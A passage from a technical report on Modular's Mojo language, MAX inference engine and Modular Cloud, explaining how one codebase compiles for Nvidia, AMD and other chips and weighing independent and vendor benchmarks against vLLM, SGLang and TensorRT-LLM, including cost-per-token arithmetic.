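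WIRED also described Modular as being in a "tricky position" because it partnered with the big chipmakers and hyperscalers while competing with their own software. WIRED did not give this as the reason for the sale, but it could have contributed. Nvidia and AMD could fund continued work on their software with chip sales, while Modular had to make its software pay for itself. Mojo made that harder. ABI calls the language both a selling point and a possible barrier to adoption, since the market runs almost entirely on Python, although Mojo can work with Python code.

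In a forum thread about the Qualcomm deal, one Modular user guessed that the team had negotiated more for long-term support and stability than for a cash-out. The four-year condition on some executives' shares is consistent with that guess but doesn't confirm it.

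## How does Modular's software run one program on different chips?

Modular's software has three layers. Mojo is the language for writing kernels, MAX turns whole models into sequences of kernels and serves them, and Modular Cloud runs MAX for customers who don't want to run it themselves. In the talk *The Modular Platform*, Modular's chief scientist, Dakkak (2026), blamed the industry's trouble on the chipmakers' own tools, which form the bottom layer of the software stack. Modular responded by creating Mojo as a new language for that layer.

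### Types, ownership and compile-time parameters

Mojo looks like Python but compiles to machine code. A Python variable can hold a number and later hold text, so the computer has to check its type at every operation. Mojo's compiler determines the types before the program runs and can pick a matching instruction, such as one that adds eight numbers at once.

The compiler also tracks which part of a program owns each value, so it can insert the code that frees memory, which CUDA programmers write by hand, and catch some references to memory that is no longer valid. For example, appending to a list can move the whole list to a larger block of memory, leaving an older reference to one of its elements pointing to the wrong place. The compiler reports this mistake as of version 1.0, which Modular released in August 2026. Kernels can use raw pointers, which skip these checks.

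Portability depends mostly on a different feature, compile-time parameters. The *Parameterization* page of the Mojo manual defines a parameter as an extra input, written in square brackets, that a function receives during compilation, whereas ordinary arguments are passed when the program runs. The compiler makes a separate version of the function for each set of parameter values, with the values written in as constants. The manual compares this to C++ templates and gives the example of a matrix multiplication that selects its algorithm based on the size of the matrices.

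Facts about the chip can also be compile-time constants. Mojo's standard library includes *info*, which lists about 40 GPUs with their thread-group width, fast shared memory and register limits. A kernel can look up these numbers during compilation, or test whether the target is a CPU, a GPU or an NPU. The compiler then drops the branches that don't apply, so the finished kernel has no checks for other chips to slow it down.

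### From source code to a chip's instructions

Mojo's compiler is built on MLIR, which *MLIR Fundamentals* (Pienaar, 2022) describes as a set of reusable components for "progressive lowering". Lowering means replacing an operation with simpler ones that are closer to the hardware. Each level has its own vocabulary of operations, called a dialect. The levels are useful because some improvements are easy only before the code has been lowered too far. For example, a compiler can easily combine "multiply these matrices" with "add this vector", but it can hardly recognise these operations after turning them into loops and memory reads.

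A Mojo program that uses a GPU goes through these steps:

1. The parser turns the source code into MLIR. Most compilers build a syntax tree first, but Lattner told PLDB, a database of programming languages, that Mojo's front end generates MLIR directly. At this level the parameters do not yet have values.
2. The compiler fills in the parameters, runs any compile-time code and creates the specialised versions of each function. This step is called elaboration.
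3. The compiler cuts out the functions meant for the GPU and puts them in a separate module. Some instructions exist on only one maker's chips, and for these the library uses that maker's dialect, NVVM for Nvidia or ROCDL for AMD.
4. LLVM takes over. Its back end for the chosen chip assigns registers, orders the instructions and writes the output. For Nvidia's GPUs the output is PTX, the intermediate form that Nvidia's driver can translate.
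5. The compiler stores the GPU code inside the CPU program as data. When the program runs, it passes this code to the driver, copies the inputs to the GPU and starts the kernel.

Chen and Dakkak (2025) presented this process to LLVM's developers in *Mojo GPU Compilation*. In a poster with the same title, Dakkak and Chen explain that the compiler handles all of an AI model's many kernels together up to step 4 and then runs LLVM on them in parallel, because this is faster than putting each kernel through the whole process separately. Compiling them separately would have made them easier to debug.

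Mojo still needs the chipmakers' drivers, although the poster also advertises GPU programs made "without using vendor toolkits or libraries". That claim is true of the chipmakers' compilers for CUDA and HIP code and of their kernel libraries. According to Modular's installation guide, *Packages*, Nvidia's GPUs need driver version 580 or later. With an older driver, the user has to point Mojo to ptxas, Nvidia's tool for turning PTX into machine code. Either way, Nvidia's software does this last translation. Apple's GPUs need Apple's Metal tools, and AMD's MI355X needs version 7.0 or later of ROCm, AMD's counterpart to the CUDA platform. Modular's product page, *GenAI-native serving and modeling, built for performance*, says that MAX "doesn't depend on PyTorch, CUDA, or ROCm". That is compatible with the guide if the guide means only the driver that comes with ROCm 7.0, which seems likely.

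### A worked example: adding up numbers

Suppose a kernel has to add up a long list of numbers, and each block of 256 threads adds 256 of them. The GPU runs the threads of a block in smaller groups. Threads in the same group can read each other's registers directly, which is very fast, but they have to use shared memory to exchange data with other groups. The best way to add the numbers therefore depends on the group size, which is 32 threads on Nvidia's GPUs and 64 on AMD's data-centre GPUs.

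In simplified Mojo, the kernel looks like this:

```
def block_sum[THREADS: Int, WIDTH: Int](x, result):
    comptime GROUPS = THREADS // WIDTH
    var partial = shared_array[GROUPS]()        # one slot per group

    var v = x[global_idx.x]                     # one number per thread
    comptime for i in range(log2(WIDTH)):
        v += shuffle_down(v, WIDTH >> (i + 1))  # add a neighbour's value

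    if lane_id() == 0:                          # first thread of each group
        partial[thread_idx.x // WIDTH] = v
    barrier()                                   # wait for all the groups

    if thread_idx.x == 0:
        var total = 0.0
        comptime for g in range(GROUPS):
            total += partial[g]
        result[block_idx.x] = total

block_sum[256, WARP_SIZE]                       # 32 or 64, set by the target
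```

On an Nvidia GPU, the compiler sets `WIDTH` to 32. Each thread adds the value held by the thread 16 places further along, then repeats this at distances of 8, 4, 2 and 1. After these five rounds, the first thread in the group has the sum of all 32 numbers. The block has 8 groups, so it stores 8 partial sums of 4 bytes each, using 32 bytes of shared memory, and one thread adds them up.

On AMD's MI300X, `WIDTH` is 64. From the same source code, the compiler produces six rounds, starting 32 places along. The block has 4 groups, so it stores 4 partial sums in 16 bytes. The two totals may differ in the last digits because the chips add the numbers in a different order and round off at different points.

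If the programmer had written 32 into the code, the kernel would still run on the MI300X but would give the wrong answer. Each group's first thread would collect only 32 of the group's 64 numbers. The kernel would also add whatever was in four slots that no thread had filled.

Programmers rarely write these rounds themselves. Implexa's *mojo gpu fundamentals*, a guide for CUDA programmers, lists a library function, `warp.sum`, that performs them all in one call. Checking the maker's name would not be enough to determine the group size, because AMD's Radeon gaming GPUs use groups of 32.

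### Choosing a tile size

Matrix multiplication also depends on the amount of shared memory. Take two matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers at two bytes each. Every number in the result needs a full row of one matrix and a full column of the other, or 16 KB of data. If the GPU fetched that data separately for each of the 16.8 million results, it would read about 275 GB. A block that computes a tile of 128 × 128 results can reuse each row and column 128 times, which cuts the total to 2.1 GB. With tiles of 64 × 64, the total is 4.3 GB. (Caches absorb some of these reads in every case.)

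The rows and columns are too long for shared memory, so the block works through them in slices, say 64 numbers deep. To fetch the next slices while it computes on the current ones, a kernel keeps several stages in memory. The space it needs is:

shared memory = stages × (tile height + tile width) × depth × bytes per number

One stage of a 128 × 128 tile with a depth of 64 takes (128 + 128) × 64 × 2 = 32,768 bytes, or 32 KB. *SM Architecture*, by jvoltci, uses a three-stage version of this tile, which takes 96 KB, as an example for Nvidia's H100.

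| GPU | Threads per group | Shared memory per processor | 32 KB stages that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and B200 | 32 | 228 KB | 7 |
| AMD MI355X | 64 | 160 KB | 5 |
| AMD MI300X | 64 | 64 KB | 2 |
| AMD Radeon | 32 | 32 KB | 1 |

The memory sizes come from Mojo's table. The three-stage kernel fits on the H100 and the MI355X but not on the MI300X. A Mojo programmer can make the number of stages a parameter and have the compiler calculate it from the target's memory. The MI300X would then get two stages, which fill its shared memory. The programmer might prefer to halve the depth to 32, so that three stages take 48 KB and leave some room.

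The group width affects how the block divides the tile. With 256 threads, each thread keeps 64 of the 16,384 running totals in its registers on either maker's chip. A group of 32 threads therefore covers 2,048 totals, for example a 32 × 64 patch, while a group of 64 covers a 64 × 64 patch.

This arithmetic only shows which settings fit. Someone still has to find the fastest, from experience or by trying them, and Sharma and colleagues found in their tests that a bad choice can make the code much slower. Some differences are also hard to express as a number, such as the way Hu and colleagues' fastest AMD kernel divided the work between thread groups. Handling a difference like that in Mojo would mean writing a second version of the main loop and choosing between the two during compilation.

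### What a new chip needs

In *Supporting New Accelerators in Mojo*, a thread on Modular's forum, Lattner describes the work of adding support for a new chip. The compiler needs a code generator for the chip, and the runtime needs a driver that can find the device, copy data and start kernels. Engineers then adapt the kernel library, add tools such as debuggers and profilers, and tune for speed.

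A user asked in *How can hardware companies expand mojo and max* how these companies could prepare, and Modular advised building a good code generator, such as an LLVM back end, that handles registers and scheduling and gives programmers access to the chip's special instructions. Mojo also needs a short description of the target, which includes the architecture's name and how the chip lays out data in memory, according to Modular's documentation. A plug-in can supply such details for hardware that the standard library doesn't recognise, according to Mojo's *GPUInfo*.

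Getting started on a new chip takes little work if Mojo already supports a similar one. In *CDNA2 / MI250X support?*, a user asking about AMD's older MI250X learned that adding an entry to one file should be enough to run a simple vector addition, but that complex models might need more code. Modular now lists the MI250X as compatible for development.

Tools can take a surprising amount of work. To print messages from AMD's GPUs, Modular rewrote the printing code in Mojo down to the lowest level, because the existing method would have added a dependency on OpenCL, an older system for programming accelerators. But performance usually takes the most work, and Lattner writes that it is never "done". He expects the total work to be proportional to "how weird" the chip is compared with those that MAX already supports.

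Google's TPU is quite unusual because it is not a GPU. Modular says that HTEC, an engineering company, added TPU support with a few engineers in a few months, while Modular only assisted. Modular also says that its recent ports to custom chips took less than a tenth of the usual effort, but it gives no figures for the ports or for the usual effort.

Outsiders can now study the existing ports. Modular made the Mojo compiler's source public in August 2026. *Mojo is now open source!* (2026) said the company was not yet ready to accept outside changes to the compiler but aimed to do so by the end of the year. In October, Modular published the rest of MAX, including the back ends for CPUs and GPUs (*MAX is now source available and open to everyone*).

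### How MAX turns a model into kernels

Developers describe a model to MAX in Python, much as they would in PyTorch, or use one of the models that come with it. MAX converts the description into a graph, in which each point is an operation and each connection is an array of numbers passing from one operation to the next. These graphs use only 135 kinds of operation. *MAX's JIT Graph Compiler* (Boulala, 2025) traces how MAX handles a small example that multiplies two matrices, adds a bias, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

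The graph compiler first works out the size of each array and calculates anything that doesn't depend on the input. Then it fuses operations. Without fusion, the example needs three kernels. The multiplication writes its result to main memory, the addition reads it and writes a new one, and ReLU does the same. For a result of 4,096 × 4,096 16-bit numbers, each read or write moves 34 MB, so the five together move 168 MB. With fusion, the compiler passes the addition and ReLU to the multiplication kernel as a small function, which the kernel applies to each number just before storing it. This leaves only one 34 MB write.

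At the B200's memory speed of 8 terabytes a second, fusion saves about 17 microseconds. That is substantial compared with the multiplication, which takes at least 62 microseconds at the chip's peak speed. Fusion also means the GPU has two fewer kernels to start.

The graph compiler decides what it can fuse by reading only the kernel's signature, the part of the Mojo code that lists its inputs and outputs. A customer can therefore write a kernel for a new operation and have MAX fuse it as it would a built-in one.

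In the last stage, the compiler plans where each array will go in memory and compiles the kernels. MAX ships the kernels as packages rather than finished machine code, and compiles them for the chip that is present. Compiling them can make the first start slow, so MAX caches the results at several levels.

Boulala presents this design as a compromise. Hand-written kernels are fast and predictable, but each one covers only a few cases. Compilers that generate everything cover far more, but their code tends to be slower and less predictable. MAX uses hand-written Mojo for the demanding kernels and a compiler to join the pieces. An engineer therefore still has to write a fast matrix multiplication for a new chip, because the graph compiler cannot produce one.

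Large models also have to be split across several chips. The May 2026 release added a Python interface that does this with a single compile call, according to Modular's *What's new* (2026). The developer specifies which arrays to copy to every GPU and which to divide among them. Google's Gemma 3 was the first model to use the interface on several GPUs.

### Batching and the KV cache

MAX's server accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's, so an application written for OpenAI's models needs few changes to use it. The server batches requests from many users, as vLLM does, and memory often limits the batch size.

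For every token, the attention operation calculates two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses again for all later tokens. The server stores them in the KV cache to avoid recalculating them. In a model with 32 layers, each layer might store 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers per token. At two bytes a number, one token takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or 128 KB, and a conversation of 8,192 tokens takes 1 GB. A GPU with 60 GB free after loading the weights can hold 60 such conversations.

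If the server reserved enough space for the longest conversation the model allows, say 131,072 tokens, each user would need 16 GB and the GPU would have room for only three users. Inference engines avoid this by dividing the cache into small pages and giving a conversation another page only when it needs one. The attention kernel must be written to find these scattered pages. *Modular and Qualcomm: Same code, new silicon* (Reyes, Handa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Modular's engineers had to write such a kernel for Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100, an accelerator for data centres. They also cut the cache on that chip roughly in half by storing it as 8-bit numbers.

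Operators can balance memory use against batch size, the number of requests the server processes together, themselves. In December 2024 Larson, a Modular engineer, pointed a user to a setting that limits batch size. The right limit depends on the chip's memory, so the same serving code may need different settings on different chips.

### What Modular Cloud adds

Modular Cloud handles chip selection, deployment and tuning. Customers can pay by the token for models on shared machines, or use dedicated machines, either Modular's or their own. For MiniMax, Modular wrote special kernels for the M3 model's unusual attention method and adjusted the deployment to MiniMax's traffic.

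Customers of the shared service only send requests and receive answers, so their code doesn't depend on the hardware. The same is true of any hosted service, including those that run entirely on Nvidia's GPUs. In the shared service, the portable software mainly benefits Modular, which could use it to move a model to cheaper chips.

### How much code carries over

Qualcomm and Modular promote the software as a way to change chips without rewriting code. Reyes and colleagues make the strongest claim, that developers must rewrite "none" of their software for a new accelerator. Whether that is true depends on which part of the software a developer works on.

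| Part of the software | On another GPU that MAX supports | On a new kind of chip |
|---|---|---|
| Application and model weights | unchanged | unchanged, though the weights may need another number format |
| Model description in Python | unchanged | mostly unchanged |
| Graph compiler and server | same code, different settings | mostly the same, with a new link to the driver |
| Simple kernels, such as addition | recompiled | recompiled, sometimes after small changes |
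| Matrix multiplication and attention | tuned, or a separate version | new |
| Code generator and driver | already available | needed from the chipmaker |

A company that runs a popular model on a well-supported GPU has to do little more than change the machine, because MAX compiles the model for the new chip. Some evidence from outside Modular also suggests that Mojo kernels work on more than one maker's GPUs. In the paper *Mojo* (2025), Godoy, Melnichenko and Valero-Lara ran four scientific workloads written in the language on Nvidia's H100 and AMD's MI300A. The speed varied by workload, and they found that programming in Mojo was still "fairly low-level".

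The claim is much weaker for people who write kernels. In a forum thread called *How exactly does Modular / Mojo extend beyond CPU and GPU*, a developer named Min complained that Modular's code seemed to handle different hardware with "a bunch of if/else" statements. Min wrote that the attention code split near the top into separate functions for different chips. Another user conceded that this approach had been easier for the first four targets (x86 and Arm CPUs, Nvidia and AMD GPUs) but would not scale, and pointed to the beginnings of a common interface. That interface covered drivers and memory but not tile sizes, and the same user thought a general, machine-readable tuning guide for each chip was still "a ways off".

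Modular's approach can still save work when chips need separate functions, because those functions are all in one language and one code base, and they share the compiler, the server and the simpler kernels around them. Mojo makes it easier to write several versions of a demanding kernel, but engineers still have to write each one. The May release, for instance, included a matrix kernel for NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit number format, that Modular had tuned on the B200.

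Even the model description sometimes changes. Reyes and colleagues write that they didn't "fork" the model for Qualcomm's chip, but they describe making a variant of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with operations fused specifically for that chip. They presumably did this for speed, since the ordinary description was enough to run the model.

New models, like new chips, can require new kernels. On Apple's GPUs, some models that Modular hasn't tried need kernels that don't exist yet. MAX then stops with an error while compiling the graph, before the model starts responding to users.

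### Which chips MAX and Mojo support

Modular's installation guide for the August 2026 release divides GPUs into those the company has tested for serving and those "known compatible for development". The table combines the guide's list with later announcements.

| Chips | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | tested for serving |
| Nvidia B300, B100, H200, H100, A100, A10, L40, L4 and T4; RTX 20 to 50 series; DGX Spark; Jetson Orin and Thor | known compatible for development |
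| AMD MI355X, MI325X and MI300X | tested for serving |
| AMD MI250X; Radeon RX 6900 to 9070; several GPUs built into laptop and desktop processors | known compatible for development |
| Apple M1 to M5 GPUs | in development; some models run, without the nightly tests that other GPUs get |
| Intel and AMD CPUs from about 2013 onwards; recent Arm server CPUs; Apple's CPUs | supported |
| Google TPU and AWS Trainium | support announced in August; production use planned for the following months |
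| Qualcomm Cloud AI 100 Ultra | serving models in August; wider production use planned |
| Qualcomm Dragonfly AI200 | compiler working and GPT-2 running in August |
| Qualcomm Snapdragon | work under way in September |

The Snapdragon entry comes from Ahn (2026), who covered Qualcomm's Snapdragon Summit for the Korean news site iNews24. Lattner said there that one set of software now supported chips from six major makers. He probably meant Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Google, Amazon and Qualcomm.

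The list of GPUs thoroughly tested for serving models is much shorter, with only Nvidia's B200 and three from AMD. Nvidia's H100 and H200, which many data centres use, are not on it. MAX runs on both, but a company would have to do more of its own testing before serving customers from them than it would with a B200.

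## How fast is Modular's software compared with the chipmakers' own?

In independent tests, Mojo kernels matched the chipmakers' tools on some tasks and were much slower on others, and MAX was faster than vLLM in one test and slower in another. The published measurements support a weaker claim than the "industry-leading inference performance" Modular advertised for its cloud service at its August 2026 conference. Nobody appears to have published a comparison between MAX and TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's own inference engine.

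### Independent tests of Mojo kernels

The most careful test is the 2025 study by Godoy and colleagues, most of whom work at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. They compared Mojo versions of four scientific programs with CUDA versions on Nvidia's H100 and HIP versions on AMD's MI300A. They made at least 100 runs, discarded the first, and did not fine-tune the Mojo code for either chip. In the table, 1 means Mojo was as fast as the chipmaker's tool, and higher numbers mean it was faster.

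| Program | Main limit | H100, against CUDA | MI300A, against HIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-point stencil | memory | 0.82 to 0.87 | 1.00 |
| BabelStream, four simple array operations | memory | 1.01 to 1.02 | 1.00 |
| BabelStream, dot product | memory | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| miniBUDE | arithmetic | 0.59 to 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Hartree–Fock, 64 to 256 atoms | arithmetic and atomic updates | 2.33 to 2.52 | 0.007 to 0.008 |
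| Hartree–Fock, 1,024 atoms | arithmetic and atomic updates | 0.02 | no Mojo result |

The stencil updates each cell of a three-dimensional grid from its six neighbours. On the H100, Mojo's compiler used 24 registers per thread and Nvidia's used 21, and Mojo's code made poorer use of the caches. Mojo's dot product was slower partly because the researchers kept a single portable version, while the CUDA version sets its block size to suit the particular Nvidia GPU.

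miniBUDE estimates how well two molecules fit together, and it benefits from "fast-math", a compiler option that allows less exact arithmetic in return for speed. CUDA and HIP offer this option, but Mojo did not. That accounts for much of the gap on the H100, where Mojo mostly landed between CUDA with fast-math and CUDA without it. On the MI300A, Mojo was slower than HIP either way, so something else must also have held it back.

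The Hartree–Fock program approximates how electrons behave in a group of helium atoms. Its threads add to shared totals using atomic operations, which the hardware completes one at a time so that threads do not overwrite each other's results. With 256 atoms on the H100, Mojo took 187 milliseconds and CUDA took 472. With 1,024 atoms and a more detailed model of each atom, Mojo took 147 seconds and CUDA took 2.7. On the MI300A, Mojo took 25 seconds for 256 atoms, 142 times as long as HIP. Godoy and colleagues suspected a "corner case in the language" on AMD's chips and did not draw general conclusions from the Nvidia results. They also warned against averaging the Hartree–Fock ratios, because Mojo's faster result on one chip would hide its much slower result on the other.

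Decoding for a single user is memory-bound, like the stencil and BabelStream programs, so their results are fairly encouraging for chatbots. But none of the four programs multiplies large matrices or computes attention, so the results are better evidence about the Mojo language than about the hand-written kernels in MAX. The tests also used an early version of Mojo. Support for AMD's MI300 series had arrived only in June 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the tests since Mojo 1.0 came out in August 2026.

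There is little evidence on kernels from 2026. *A Promising Tool for Scalable Financial AI Efficiency* (2026) puts Mojo within 10% to 20% of hand-tuned C++ or CUDA, but its chart adapts earlier benchmarks, including Modular's own, and adds no new measurements.

Automatika Robotics ran a new test, which one of its developers describes in the forum thread *Mojo for Robotics*. The developer moved six navigation kernels to Mojo with the help of Anthropic's Claude. On an Nvidia RTX A5000, the Mojo version scored 5,001 possible robot paths in 15.97 milliseconds, compared with 16.36 for the company's existing version. That is a good result for an untuned first attempt. The existing version used SYCL, another portable programming system, so the test shows that Mojo can keep up with a portable rival, but not how either compares with code written directly in CUDA.

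### Outside tests of MAX and Modular Cloud

Two small tests of MAX against vLLM, both using Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model, gave opposite results.

Vast.ai, a marketplace for renting GPUs, ran the first of these tests in July 2025. *Modular MAX vs vLLM Performance Comparison on Vast.ai* (2025) reports 89.9 tokens a second for MAX and 75.9 for vLLM, a lead of 18%. The test sent five prompts one after another, and its script estimated the number of tokens by counting words in each piece of text it received. Without the first request, MAX's lead is still about 16%. Vast.ai also reported that MAX cut the average time to first token (the wait before an answer begins) from 0.215 to 0.111 seconds, but that gap came from vLLM's first request, which took 0.698 seconds. The median times were almost the same, at 0.086 seconds for MAX and 0.085 for vLLM.

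The second test comes from *Inference performance issue*, a user's post on Modular's forum in autumn 2025. The user ran MAX 25.6 and vLLM 0.10.1.1 on an H100 with ten concurrent requests, each with 200 tokens in and 200 out. MAX produced 800 tokens a second and vLLM 1,324. MAX also took twice as long to start answering, at 40 milliseconds. Modular's staff reproduced the result and confirmed that MAX was using the right number format. Turning on prefix caching, which reuses work on repeated openings of prompts, narrowed the gap but did not close it. The staff fairly noted that Modular normally tests with more realistic sets of prompts, but that doesn't explain why MAX was slower in this test.

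The larger public benchmarks do not show how MAX compares with the chipmakers' own software. The research firm SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, which repeatedly tests engines on many chips. The firm's *Running MiniMax M3 on B200* covers 263 configurations tested between June and October 2026, using vLLM, vLLM with Nvidia's Dynamo software, and TensorRT-LLM, but not MAX. The academic comparison *Bench360* (2025) also does not include MAX.

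Modular Cloud has had more outside testing. Artificial Analysis, a firm that measures commercial AI services, compared ten providers of Google's Gemma 4 31B, using prompts of 10,000 tokens by default. With the model's reasoning mode off, Modular was fastest at 290 tokens a second, ahead of SambaNova at 205 and FriendliAI at 154. It also began answering soonest, after 0.39 seconds. With reasoning on, SambaNova, which makes its own chips, reached 488 tokens a second, and Modular reached 290.

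These speeds change over time. Artificial Analysis's autumn 2026 overview of Modular's service listed the model without reasoning at about 220 tokens a second, roughly a quarter below the other figure. That would still have been faster than SambaNova's 205.

Modular did less well with MiniMax's M3, although it had written special kernels for that model. Artificial Analysis compared ten providers and found that CoreWeave, Fireworks and Nebius completed tasks fastest. Modular was not in the top three for time to first token or price either.

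The speed of a hosted service depends on the chips, the number format and other customers' traffic as well as the engine. Modular served Gemma in the 4-bit NVFP4 format, and a provider using 8-bit numbers would have moved twice as much data for each token. The Gemma results are good evidence that Modular can run a fast service, but they don't measure how much of the speed comes from MAX.

### Modular's and its customers' figures

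Modular's own comparisons are more favourable. In April 2026, Modular's *Day Zero Launch* claimed 15% higher throughput (tokens per second across all users) than vLLM for Gemma 4 on Nvidia's B200. By late May, *Three trends from MLSys 2026* (Dunn-OConnor, Zhang and Liu, 2026) put the advantage at 50% for the model's 31-billion-weight version. The same post also gives results for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 language model and the image generator Flux.2.

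Modular (2026) also published a comparison with SGLang, another open-source engine, from its work with the healthcare company Hippocratic AI. In the table, "slowest 1%" refers to P99, the time within which 99% of requests finish.

| Reported by | Model | Chip | Baseline | Reported advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, April 2026 | Gemma 4 | B200 | vLLM | 15% higher throughput |
| Modular, May 2026 | Gemma 4 31B | B200 | vLLM | 1.5 times the throughput; first token 2.5 times faster at the slowest 1% |
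| Modular, May 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | B200 | vLLM | 1.5 times the throughput; median first token 5.5 times faster |
| Modular, May 2026 | Flux.2-dev | B200 | PyTorch Diffusers with torch.compile | 6.9 times faster |
| Modular, May 2026 | Flux.2-dev | MI355X | PyTorch Diffusers with torch.compile | 3.8 times faster |
| Modular with Hippocratic AI, May 2026 | models with over 400 billion weights | B300 | SGLang | complete answers about 22% faster on average, 30% at the slowest 1% |

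The post by Dunn-OConnor and colleagues does not give the request pattern, the number of users or the software versions, so outsiders can't reproduce its ratios. Its times to first token are especially hard to interpret because a small difference in capacity can cause a large difference in waiting time.

Modular's two figures for Kimi K2.5 could both reflect a single 1.5-times advantage in capacity, measured at a load that vLLM could barely handle. Suppose one server can finish 10 requests a second, another can finish 15, and 8.9 requests arrive every second. In the simplest queueing model, the average time a request spends waiting and being processed is 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals), which is 0.91 seconds on the slower server and 0.16 on the faster one, a ratio of about 5.5. Real engines process requests in batches, so this queueing model is only a rough guide.

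The Flux.2 ratios look impressive partly because the baseline is Diffusers, a general-purpose library for image models. Beating it by a factor of 6.9 doesn't show that MAX beats Nvidia's best software. The ratios also don't mean that MAX works less well on AMD's chip, since Diffusers may run better there.

Dunn-OConnor and colleagues also report that Modular's matrix-multiplication kernel reaches 1,770 trillion operations a second on the B200. If that figure is for 16-bit numbers, it is about 80% of the chip's peak. Hu and colleagues measured 1,570 trillion for Nvidia's own library on the same chip. The comparison suggests that Modular's best kernels are similar in speed to Nvidia's, but it doesn't show which is faster because the two tests may have used different matrices.

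Hippocratic's figures are more useful than a synthetic test because they come from a real customer's models. Answers began in under half a second on average, even with many simultaneous calls. But Modular's engineers helped integrate MAX, and Modular does not say how well Hippocratic had tuned its SGLang deployment. Hippocratic has also reported gains from other work. DigitalOcean's *Hippocratic AI* credits DigitalOcean's infrastructure and Hippocratic's changes to its own models with cutting the slowest 1% of response times by 40% and doubling throughput.

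The speech company Inworld (2025) compared its Modular-based service with an unmodified vLLM version. It reported that the first two seconds of audio arrived about 70% faster and that it could charge about 60% less than it otherwise would. Modular's page on MiniMax quotes that company's co-founder praising the "cost per token" but gives no number with the quotation. According to NAND Research's *Modular ModCon 2026* (2026), an analyst's report on the August conference, Modular's production record beyond showcase customers such as MiniMax "remains thin".

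### Why the winner changes from test to test

Which engine is faster can depend on the number of simultaneous requests. *Inference Validation for Regulated AI* (Akre, Bobalo and Dobbali, 2026) compared TensorRT-LLM with vLLM on an Nvidia L40S, using an 8-billion-weight Alibaba Qwen model. At default settings, TensorRT-LLM had 35% higher throughput with one request at a time, but vLLM had 19% higher throughput with 100. MAX was not in the test, but the number of requests may also explain why it beat vLLM on Vast.ai's sequential prompts and lost with ten requests at a time. This is a guess, because the two tests also used different software versions and probably different GPUs.

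The result also matters for Modular's claims, most of which compare its software with vLLM. With few users, an engine could beat vLLM by 15% and still be slower than Nvidia's own.

Tuning can matter more than the choice of engine. In a separate test on an H100, Akre and colleagues' notes attribute a 2.55-fold rise in TensorRT-LLM's throughput to one scheduler setting, which let it admit more requests at once. They also tried speculative decoding, in which the system drafts several tokens cheaply and the full model then checks them together. With 64 simultaneous requests, it raised TensorRT-LLM's throughput by 45% and lowered vLLM's by 20%. A company that tunes its own engine and leaves a competitor's at its defaults can therefore produce a large advantage without misreporting anything. (Akre and colleagues measured each configuration only once, so the small differences in their results may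 be noise.)

Which software is fastest also depends on the chip. In *Bench360*, SGLang had the highest throughput on Nvidia's A10 and vLLM had the highest on the A30, with the same models in the same 16-bit format.

Results also go out of date quickly. Modular's claimed lead on Gemma 4 grew from 15% to 50% in about eight weeks, though the April figure may refer to a different version of the model. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* warns that companies often submit software built specially for a benchmark. SemiAnalysis therefore keeps rerunning its tests on software that anyone can get.

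Even two results from the same benchmark may not be comparable. SemiAnalysis lists 51,832 tokens a second per B200 for MiniMax M3 when each user receives 75 tokens a second. SemiAnalysis' *Running MiniMax M3 on B300* lists only 8,460 for the newer B300 at the same speed per user. The B200 figure comes from long coding sessions, and the B300 figure comes from single questions with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. In a coding session, much of each request repeats text the server has already processed, which probably explains most of the difference.

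### From tokens per second to dollars

A buyer usually cares about the cost of a given amount of work at an acceptable speed. The conversion is simple:

cost per million tokens = price per chip-hour × 1,000,000 ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600)

SemiAnalysis' *Running MiniMax M3 on H100* reports that with vLLM, each H100 handles 1,141 tokens a second, or 4.11 million an hour, while every user receives 50 a second. SemiAnalysis estimates that a hyperscaler charges $1.17 an hour for each H100, so a million tokens cost 28 cents.

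Faster answers cost more because the chip can serve fewer people at once. At 200 tokens a second for each user, its total output falls to 505 tokens a second and the cost rises to 64 cents. A seller can quote the high total from the first setting and the faster answers from the second, but no customer gets both.

The count includes the tokens in the prompt. The chip processes 8,000 prompt tokens for every 1,000 answer tokens, so the cost per million answer tokens is nine times the cost per million total tokens, or about $2.56. Comparing one company's cost for all tokens with another's cost for answer tokens alone would make the first company look far cheaper than it is.

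If MAX delivered 1.5 times vLLM's throughput on this workload, the cost would fall from 28 to 19 cents. Nobody has shown that it does, since Modular's figure comes from other models on another chip. In the forum user's test, MAX was slower, producing 800 output tokens a second to vLLM's 1,324. At $1.17 an hour, a million output tokens would cost 41 cents with MAX and 25 cents with vLLM.

The choice of chip and supplier can matter as much as the engine. At SemiAnalysis' retail price of $1.78 an hour for an H100, the 28 cents rises to 43, which would cancel out a 1.5-fold gain in speed. On a B300 at $2.26 an hour, with 4-bit instead of 8-bit numbers, vLLM handles 11,209 tokens a second and the cost drops to 5.6 cents. Akre and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect. One of their two cloud machines cost 81% more per hour than the other but did about twice the work, so each request cost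 1% to 15% less.

Modular advertises "70% total cost savings" with TensorWave, a cloud provider that uses AMD's GPUs. At the same price per hour, a 70% saving would require 3.3 times the throughput. If the AMD chips cost 40% less per hour than the ones they replaced, twice the throughput would be enough. It is unclear how much of the saving comes from Modular's software and how much from cheaper hardware.

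### Speed on other makers' chips

Leaving aside Qualcomm's chips, the published accelerator comparisons cover only Nvidia and AMD. The evidence for AMD is limited to the four scientific programs and Modular's Flux.2 result. The comparisons with vLLM and SGLang that specify a chip were all run on Nvidia GPUs, so there is no comparable measurement of how fast MAX serves a language model on AMD GPUs.

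Modular has shown that code runs on Apple's GPUs, but not that it runs as fast as Apple's own software. Dunn-OConnor and colleagues describe an AI agent translating a CUDA kernel into a Mojo version that works on Nvidia, AMD and Apple hardware, but give no speeds for it. There also appear to be no published speed comparisons for Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium. Automatika plans to run its navigation kernels on AMD's Strix Halo and two of Nvidia's Jetson chips, which would add no results for Apple, Google or Amazon.

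## Why did Qualcomm want Modular?

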